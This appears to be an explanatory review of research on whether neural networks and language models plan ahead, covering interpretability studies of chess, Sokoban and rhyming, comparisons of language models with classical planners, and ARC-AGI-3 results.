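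In Othello, models fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but their boards still had the right set of legal moves. The models had kept little beyond what they needed to predict the next move. The transformer pretrained on 20 million Othello games was also no better than the same network without that training at treating identical boards alike.

These were specialised networks, trained from scratch on a single kind of sequence. A large language model may do better because its training includes physics textbooks and game rules as well as examples. The 2024 study also tested language models on one task, seating three people in a row. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set but not the other.

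### Can anyone test the view?

"Out of distribution" has a clear meaning only if the training distribution is known. Vafa and colleagues had all the training routes and could make sure that no pair of start and destination appeared in both training and testing. Outsiders cannot do this with GPT or Gemini, whose developers keep the training data secret, so they rely on indirect evidence that a task is new. The SIMA Team chose the game ASKA partly because it was new, released in June 2024, but noted that it shares gathering, crafting and combat with the training games. Newly generated puzzles don't solve the problem, since a model may already know a general method for them.

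Publishing the data would not settle the question either, because someone would still have to decide what makes two situations similar. Gato had trained on many other Atari games, so Boxing seemed familiar. Its developers suggested only after seeing the result that Boxing's images were too different from those of the other games. For the orbit model, a new question about an old solar system was unfamiliar, even though a new solar system was not.

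This view risks being untestable, because a task can be called familiar whenever a model succeeds at it and unfamiliar whenever it fails. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) takes flat scores in an obscure game as evidence that models are still limited by their training distributions, but acknowledges that the boundaries of those distributions have become harder to understand.

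The view makes testable predictions when researchers control the training data. Someone who knew only what the taxi models had trained on could have predicted which would handle detours. Saparov and colleagues' small networks could look only slightly further ahead than their training had required, as the view would also suggest.

Other results count against the stronger form of this view. o1-preview solved some Blocksworld problems written in random strings, which shows that a model can cope with wording it has never seen. Seeing many examples of a problem also does not guarantee that a model learns a method for solving it. Xu and colleagues' models failed on six-step star graphs even after training on them, while some models trained only on shorter graphs succeeded.

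## Do networks look ahead internally?

The explanations so far differ on whether a network represents future steps and uses them to choose an action, or only reacts to patterns in the current situation. Researchers can't tell which from good play alone, because well-trained reactions can look like foresight. They have therefore begun to study *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and output.

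Researchers use two main tools to test whether networks look ahead. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict information, such as a later move, from a network's activations. An *intervention* changes the activations to see whether the output changes as expected. Interventions give stronger evidence because a network may contain information that it never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, but the task requires no planning.

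### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to play chess without a search program. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in every position, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. The transformer, which had 270 million parameters and 16 layers, learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone.

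Training a network to reproduce another system's results is called *distillation*. In this case, the researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins, and the network learned to give each bin a probability. To play, it evaluates each legal move *a* in position *s* and picks the one with the highest expected value,

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ zᵢ · P(zᵢ | *s*, *a*),

where zᵢ is the win percentage that bin *i* stands for. Suppose that Stockfish's search finds that giving up a queen leads to checkmate three moves later. The training example contains only the position, the queen move and a value of 100%. From many such examples, the network could learn what winning sacrifices look like, or it could learn to work out the checkmate internally. Its play would be strong either way.

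The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network had not simply memorised them.

The network's known weaknesses come partly from its input, which is only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time and allow a draw. When it is winning easily, many moves fall into the top bin, and it may switch between winning plans without finishing the game. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters passed over a checkmate in three moves for one in five. The team added a fix for each problem. In easily won positions, Stockfish chooses among the network's top moves, so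 the ratings are not entirely free of search. The network also made occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may exploit more than people do.

Extra layers could give a network room to look further ahead. In tests on smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell back to 79.5% with 32. The design also matters, since Ruoss and colleagues report that the chess-specific transformers in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) beat theirs at a comparable size.

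### Future moves inside Leela

Interventions on a similar network give direct evidence of look-ahead. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied how the network chooses moves without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can see what information it associates with each square.

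They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

To test this, the team made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both versions, copied its activations for one square at one layer from the changed version into the original, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), fell. Copying the third move's destination square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying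 the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding that one, the changed square and the first move's destination, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The team also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. One attention component in the twelfth layer often links the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that link to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

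These results come from difficult puzzles, and the effects were stronger when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. They also cover only one line of play, so they show look-ahead but not a search that compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested later moves and alternative lines. The fifth move mattered in most types of puzzle, although the size of the effect varied greatly. The seventh seemed close to the limit, because a probe could predict it only poorly, though better than from an untrained network. In puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares for one line often made Leela choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one.

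Even when look-ahead works, it does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, stopping at an earlier layer would have given the correct move, but the final output was wrong. The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results on these puzzles as on the ones Leela solved.

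In most of these puzzles, the correct move belonged to a line with a sacrifice, but Leela usually played a quieter move. When the researchers adjusted its activations to counter a bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that a network failed to look ahead.

### Whole plans in a Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports plans that reach much further. The network it studies plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, without a built-in world model. It is a *recurrent* network, not a transformer. It runs the same layers three times per move and carries its activations over from one run to the next.

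The team trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the player will later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box will later leave it and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes for the player and the boxes, often covering the rest of the level.

The routes also changed as the network ran. Several grew at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, the first route for a box led down a corridor and would have blocked the player's way to another box. The network then replaced it with a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, which gave the network extra computation, its internal plans became more accurate.

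To test whether the plans control the player, the team built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They then edited the plan directly. If *g* is the list of 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square, and *w* is the direction a probe had learned for "a box will leave this square to the right", the edit is

*g*′ = *g* + *w*.

They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for these edits and for random vectors of similar size.

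| Layer edited | Player's route | With random directions | Box's route | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely, but editing the third layer worked far better than chance for both kinds of route. The evidence that the network *searches* for its plans is weaker, because it rests largely on examples that the researchers inspected by eye. They also leave open whether networks can learn to plan this way in all kinds of environments.

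### Rhymes chosen before the line

These networks each play one game. The best-known evidence of lookahead in a language model comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The researchers trained a second model to approximate Claude's computations using 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how these features affected each other and tested the results by changing the activity inside Claude itself.

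In one couplet, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a different line ending in "habit". The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line by promoting the comparison "like a", which sets up the rhyme. This example is evidence of planning seven words ahead.

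When the team inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either Claude does not always plan its rhymes or the method misses some of the plans. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

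### Do other language models do the same?

Work from 2026 suggests that the couplet result does not hold for every model. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at a single token in a new poem. This usually changed both the rhyme and the words before it. For example, after a line ending in "brick", one model wrote that a house had endured "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it wrote "sun and rain" instead. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

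Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, which requires a representation of the coming word both to cause that word and to shape the text before it so that the word fits. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five Qwen-3 models they tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Suppressing that model's features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the model was preparing for the word after the article.

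In couplets, the same models met only half of the standard. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final word of the second, but the new second line did not lead up to its rhyme any better than the original had. The larger models mostly began the second line with little planning, then retrieved the rhyme from the first line near the end.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes can mislead because they can detect information a model doesn't use. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, but the other models almost never did. They relied on the last word of the first line instead.

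This also explains much of the disagreement with Maar and colleagues, who could steer every model at the last word of the first line but could strongly steer only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B at the line break. Steering at the last word may only change the sound that the model later attends to, which would change the rhyme even if the model had planned nothing. However, Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word of ordinary couplets and asked the models to fill in the missing word. All 23 models restored the rhyme more often than chance, so the second lines did lead towards it to some extent.

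Probe results can also depend on how much a model has already written. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), the activations of Llama and Qwen models generating random samples predicted nearby tokens much better than distant ones, and the predictions improved as the models wrote more. The improvement could mean that the models' plans became firmer, or just that their earlier output gave them a clearer pattern to continue.

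### Depth and generality

Transformers can look ahead within a single pass. Leela's network does so in chess, and disrupting its representation of a later move changes the move it makes now. Training on next-token prediction does not always prevent look-ahead either. Maar and colleagues could steer the two Gemma models at the line break even in their base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The failures on star graphs therefore show only that training on next-token prediction can fail to produce look-ahead.

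There is much less evidence about how far ahead networks look. Leela's look-ahead fades by the seventh move, counting both players' turns, which fits the view that a fixed number of layers limits how far ahead a network can plan. The Sokoban plans are longer, but that network is recurrent and can keep improving a plan by running its layers again. A language model can do something similar mainly by writing more text. A rhyme can be many words away without requiring many dependent steps, since a poet can reach "rabbit" from almost any beginning, whereas one wrong push in Sokoban can make a level impossible.

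There is also little sign of a general planning ability. Leela and the Sokoban network each trained extensively on a single game. In language models, Maar and colleagues found that the attention components that carry a rhyme forward contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe models acquiring abilities one at a time, as size and training make each one worthwhile. The language models in these studies were Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, and open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results do not establish how far the much stronger models of late 2026 look ahead before they write anything.

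## Can models plan when familiar names are removed?

In 2023, GPT-4 failed almost every Blocksworld problem when familiar names were replaced with meaningless ones. If it failed because language models only recall plans, newer models should also fail when the names are replaced, however well they do on ordinary tasks.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 small Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the names of actions and facts each time. The model solved 27 problems with all the ordinary names, 19 with half of them and 16 with none. It never refused to answer. The extra failures came from incorrectly written actions or actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. That fits the idea that unfamiliar names make the rules harder to keep track of, but a model that wasn't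 planning at all would make the same mistakes.

### A contest with classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test and gave recent models and the strongest classical planners the same tasks. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a plan counted only if the validator VAL accepted it.

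The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. One was LAMA, the usual baseline in studies of language models. The other two, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
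| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the test came out less than four months apart, in April and August 2025. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from 20 to 205 tasks probably comes from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

Earlier reasoning models had done worse on easier tasks. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 problems from older competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on, solved 63.4%. The models did well at stacking blocks and running a lift, but all struggled with two domains that require careful handling of objects. In one, a robot bartender has to keep its glasses clean and can hold only one thing at a time. In the other, robots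 tidy a house where objects block each other.

### Where the models win and lose

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead hides large differences between domains:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 29 | 34 | 21 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 23 | 44 | 38 |
| Floortile: paint floor tiles in a pattern | 21 | 25 | 10 |
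| Miconic: carry passengers in a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 16 | 14 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their goals | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport: deliver packages by road | 33 | 30 | 27 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes entirely from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where Gemini solved 89 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 and Gemini solved 156, so a different choice of domains could have reversed the order. Someone who knew which of the three planners to use in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini's 245.

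The Spanner domain shows that a task can be easy for a language model but hard for a planner. A worker walks down a one-way corridor towards a gate with loose nuts, passing spanners on the way. Each spanner works only once and the worker can't go back for more, so it makes sense to pick up every one. GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models solved all 45 tasks, while the planner LAMA solved 15.

LAMA guides its search partly by estimating the distance to the goal while ignoring everything that actions make false. This simplification usually works well. Debnath and colleagues found that a similar estimate ranked problems in three domains in nearly the same order as the length of their shortest plans, with an average correlation of 0.93. In Spanner, however, the estimate treats each spanner as reusable, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts, and the estimate does not get worse when the worker walks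 past the others.

Models did much worse in Rovers and Sokoban. Rovers requires coordinating up to 29 vehicles with different jobs, and in Sokoban a single bad push can make the goal unreachable. The failures in Miconic probably have another cause. The task needs almost no search, because a lift can always succeed by fetching and delivering passengers one at a time. All three planners solved every instance. But the plans are very long, and LAMA's longest had 1,438 steps. A model can use the right method and still make mistakes about which passengers are waiting, which would be a failure of execution. Length alone does not always cause failure, though, since GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps.

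### The same tasks in random strings

For the second half of the test, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, fact and object with a random string, which affects only the language models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of the tasks it had solved before, GPT-5 lost 26%, Gemini 3 Pro 13% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6%. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than DecStar and only three fewer than Scorpion Maidu.

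With familiar names removed, the model wrote much more intermediate text than on the ordinary tasks. It sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain a few of its failures.

A model might still recognise a famous puzzle from its rules, so Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate text. The model consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. In one case it worked out from the rules that the task was to push boxes around a grid, and named the game. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

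If its success had depended on recognising the puzzle, it should have done much worse in the domains it did not identify:

| Domains | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Four that Gemini 3.1 Pro identified | 104 | 97 |
| Four that it did not identify | 141 | 134 |

The model lost seven tasks in each group. This is the best evidence so far against the strong form of the recall view, because the model didn't have the familiar words, and apparently didn't have the puzzle's name, to help it find a stored plan.

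The evidence is limited, though. Gemini may have used knowledge of a domain without naming it in its intermediate text. Each model also had only one attempt per task, and Gemini's score in Transport rose from 30 to 34 with random names, so differences of a few tasks may be due to chance.

A more serious limitation is the choice of domains to disguise. Childsnack, Miconic and Spanner can each be solved by repeating a simple routine, and in Rovers, which is less regular, Gemini solved only 15 of the 45 disguised tasks. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can find a working routine from rules without familiar names, but weaker evidence that it can solve an unfamiliar puzzle by search when no such routine exists.

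### Any valid plan, at a high price

The contest accepted any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding a shortest plan, since some of them can guarantee that no shorter one exists. A language model can't guarantee this, even when its plan is the shortest.

Models may often find plans close to the shortest possible even without familiar names. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, from Google DeepMind, reports that reasoning models' plans in Blocksworld were nearly as short as possible, and that the models clearly outperformed the planner LAMA on complex problems. They did the same on an equivalent task about paths in a graph, whose description doesn't mention blocks or towers. But LAMA is fairly easy to beat on plan length, because it first looks for any plan and then uses the remaining time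 to shorten it.

The models also need far more computing resources. The planners used a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Jendrik Seipp, one of the team, concluded in the abstract of his talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". He would rather have models write parts of planners.

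### Poor scores on simpler questions

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), however, concluded in *ACPBench Hard* that even the best models "have a very long way to go before they can reliably plan". They asked models eight kinds of question that a planner has to answer while it searches, rather than asking for whole plans. There were ten questions of each kind in each of 13 domains. The models had to write their own answers rather than choose from a list, and a program checked the answers.

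The table illustrates each question with Sussman's three-block puzzle, in which block C starts on block A and the goal is to stack A on B and B on C. The scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview, both 2024 models, come from Kokel and colleagues. The scores for Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open model, come from *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which does not give separate figures for two of the questions.

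| Question | Example of a correct answer | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions are possible now? | Unstack C from A; pick up B | 25% | 44% | 39% |
| What would this action change? | Unstacking C frees A and fills the hand, among other changes | 78% | 89% | 76% |
| Which fact can never become true? | A is on A | 32% | 66% | 57% |
| Which action can never become possible? | Stack A on A | 1% | 12% | 7% |
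| Which step of this plan first breaks a rule? | The second, if the arm still holds C and tries to pick up B | 62% | 26% | 93% |
| Which steps of this plan are unnecessary? | Putting A on B and taking it straight off again | 54% | 46% | – |
| Which fact must every plan make true on the way? | The arm holds C | 29% | 56% | 54% |
| Which action leads towards the goal? | Unstack C from A | 55% | 80% | – |

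The first row looks the most damaging, because a system that can't say which moves are legal hardly seems able to plan. Even the few correct answers about impossible actions were often easy. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers, nine said that no such action existed, and four pointed out that a block can't be put on or taken off itself.

### How both results can hold

Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. It wrote valid plans for 157 of the competition tasks, but correctly listed the possible actions for only 5% of the questions in ACPBench Hard. It could not have written those plans if it was nearly always wrong about what the rules allow, so much of the gap must come from differences in how the two tests work.

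One difference between the studies is how much the models could write. Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 tokens of output, and the GPT OSS models to 4,000. DeepSeek-R1 often needs far more than 1,000 tokens to reach an answer, which is probably why it did worse at listing possible actions than the non-reasoning model DeepSeek V3, which scored 21%. Corrêa and colleagues kept each provider's default limit, which let Gemini use up to 65,536 tokens for reasoning.

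The scoring was also strict. A list of possible actions earned nothing if it had one action too many or too few. Suppose that eight actions are possible and a model includes each one with 90% reliability, independently of the others. It will then name all eight only

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

of the time, even if it never adds a wrong one. With partial credit, o1-preview's score would have risen from 44% to 57%. When it had to find the first faulty step in a plan, 86% of its wrong answers were off by exactly one. It therefore placed the fault within one step about 90% of the time, although its official score was 26%. Some of those errors may be miscounting rather than a misunderstanding of the rules.

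Writing a plan also doesn't require a complete list of possible actions, only one good action at each step. GPT OSS 120B never got the full list right, but it chose an action that led towards the goal 78% of the time. A missing action matters much more to a program that relies on the model for its search, because that action may be the only one that leads to a solution. Kokel and colleagues' strict scoring makes sense for their purpose, which was to find out whether models could serve as reliable parts of such a program.

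Finally, ACPBench Hard described its tasks in English, while the competition tasks were in PDDL. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL description to the English one, DeepSeek V3's average score rose from 39% to 47%.

### Newer models and the whole space of states

More room does not remove every difficulty. Huang and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B write up to 32,768 tokens, and it still listed the possible actions correctly only 39% of the time. They tested 11 open models on all 1,040 questions and looked for a pattern in which models got which questions right. The best simple description used two separate abilities:

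P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 90% and 10%, the model has a 9% chance of answering correctly.

Based on which questions were hard on each measure, Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as keeping track of what actions require and change, and the second as working out what can or can't happen anywhere in the space of possible states. The first improved greatly with larger models and written reasoning, but the second hardly improved. On questions that tested the second ability, models did much better when they only had to judge a suggested answer. They were right 63% of the time when asked whether a given action could ever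 become possible, against 50% for guessing, but less than 3% of the time when they had to name an impossible action themselves.

To test this interpretation, the team added the missing information to the prompt. A complete list of reachable facts raised Qwen3.5-27B's score at naming an unreachable fact from 55% to 70%. A partial list lowered the score to 37%, presumably because the model assumed that facts missing from the list were impossible. But a list of reachable actions raised its score at naming an impossible action only from 7% to 10%. Finding an action that is not on a list should be easy, so something besides weak exploration of the state space must be keeping that score low.

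Huang and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, and the newest model in the results on IBM's *ACPBench* page is GPT OSS 120B, from 2025. Results on a related benchmark suggest that stronger models do much better. *PetriBench* (2026) uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Each arrangement of tokens is a state, so the questions are again about which states can be reached. The table compares GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, with GPT OSS 120B.

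| Question and difficulty | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable states, easy | 89.8% | 6.0% |
| Reachable states, medium | 71.5% | 0.8% |
| Reachable states, hard | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| Deadlock (no move left), easy | 97.0% | 51.5% |
| Deadlock, medium | 92.0% | 47.0% |
| Deadlock, hard | 77.0% | 50.0% |

The strongest systems therefore probably do not share the lack of progress that Huang and colleagues found among open models of up to 27 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Terra still got about half of the hardest questions about reachable states wrong. A conventional program can answer such questions exactly if it has enough time and memory to visit every state.

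## Can models work out a new game without instructions?

PlanBench and the competition tasks give a model the rules. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, gives players "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A player sees a coloured grid and a set of permitted actions, and has to find out by playing what the actions do and how to win. The benchmark therefore tests the view that learning the rules is harder for models than planning. The best models scored below 1% in March. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another.

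### 135 handmade games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, which an in-house studio designed by hand. Each takes place on a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though many games allow only some of these. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and collide. They also tried to make every game new. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Beyond the tutorials, random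 play was supposed to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. To show that public scores prove little, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

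Before the launch, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game in the final set once, without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize says that humans score 100%, meaning that people can solve every game, but a typical person does much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

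### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because ARC Prize, following Chollet, treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring a skill. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline *h*. If the model completes the level in *a* actions, its score for that level is

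S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 25. Its efficiency is 20/25 = 0.8, and its level score is 0.8² = 64%. With 40 actions it would score 25%. With 200 it would score 1%, but ARC Prize normally stops a model at five times the baseline, which is 100 actions here. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The printed formula squares that limit, which gives a maximum of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

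Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels of which the model completes *k*, the score is

E = min((1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + *n*·Sₙ) / (1 + … + *n*)).

The left-hand term stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. Here is an invented example with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
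|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 5 |

The game score is (1 + 1.28 + 0.75) / 15, or about 20%, which is below the ceiling of 6/15 = 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Under this formula, a player who matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. A model that scores 0.5% has therefore either failed to complete most of these tutorial levels or completed them very inefficiently.

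### Trial and error in the 2025 preview

ARC Prize had tried out the format in the summer of 2025 with three public and three hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It was a small image-processing network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture and tried those more often. In one game it clicked almost 350 times without result before it learned what was clickable. It completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions in total. The other top entries were not language models either.

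Blind Squirrel, the runner-up with 6.71%, built a map of the states it had seen and stopped using actions that led in circles or did nothing. Fluxonian, an entry that did use a language model, completed only five levels but scored 8.04% because it needed far fewer actions.

These programs searched, in a sense, but they did it in the game itself, so every step they tried was a real move. A planner with a world model tries most of its alternatives in that model instead. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by brute force and set out to make the later ones harder to solve that way.

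### Near zero until the summer

The scores below come from ARC Prize's semi-private games and its standard harness.

| Model | Tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At launch, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At launch | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | At launch | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | At launch | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before July 2026 | 1.5% |
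| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation reworded its prompt around the time of that test to invite models to carry notes forward, and did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. The new prompt is unlikely to explain the later jumps, however. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, though there was time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort.

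### What GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got wrong

A score near zero doesn't show where a player went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 records of the two models playing public games. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person then checked the findings. The analysis found three common patterns.

The most frequent failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it to reproduce a target picture. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one action rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another pour or dip paint. It never connected the two observations, and it scored 0%.

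Models also mistook the games for others they knew. In ls20, the player moves around a map and changes a symbol until it matches another. GPT-5.5 took the game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and spent its actions testing that theory. Elsewhere, models took what they saw for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban. Superficial resemblances led them to the wrong rules in these games, whereas in disguised Blocksworld, recognising a familiar puzzle can save a model from having to work out a method.

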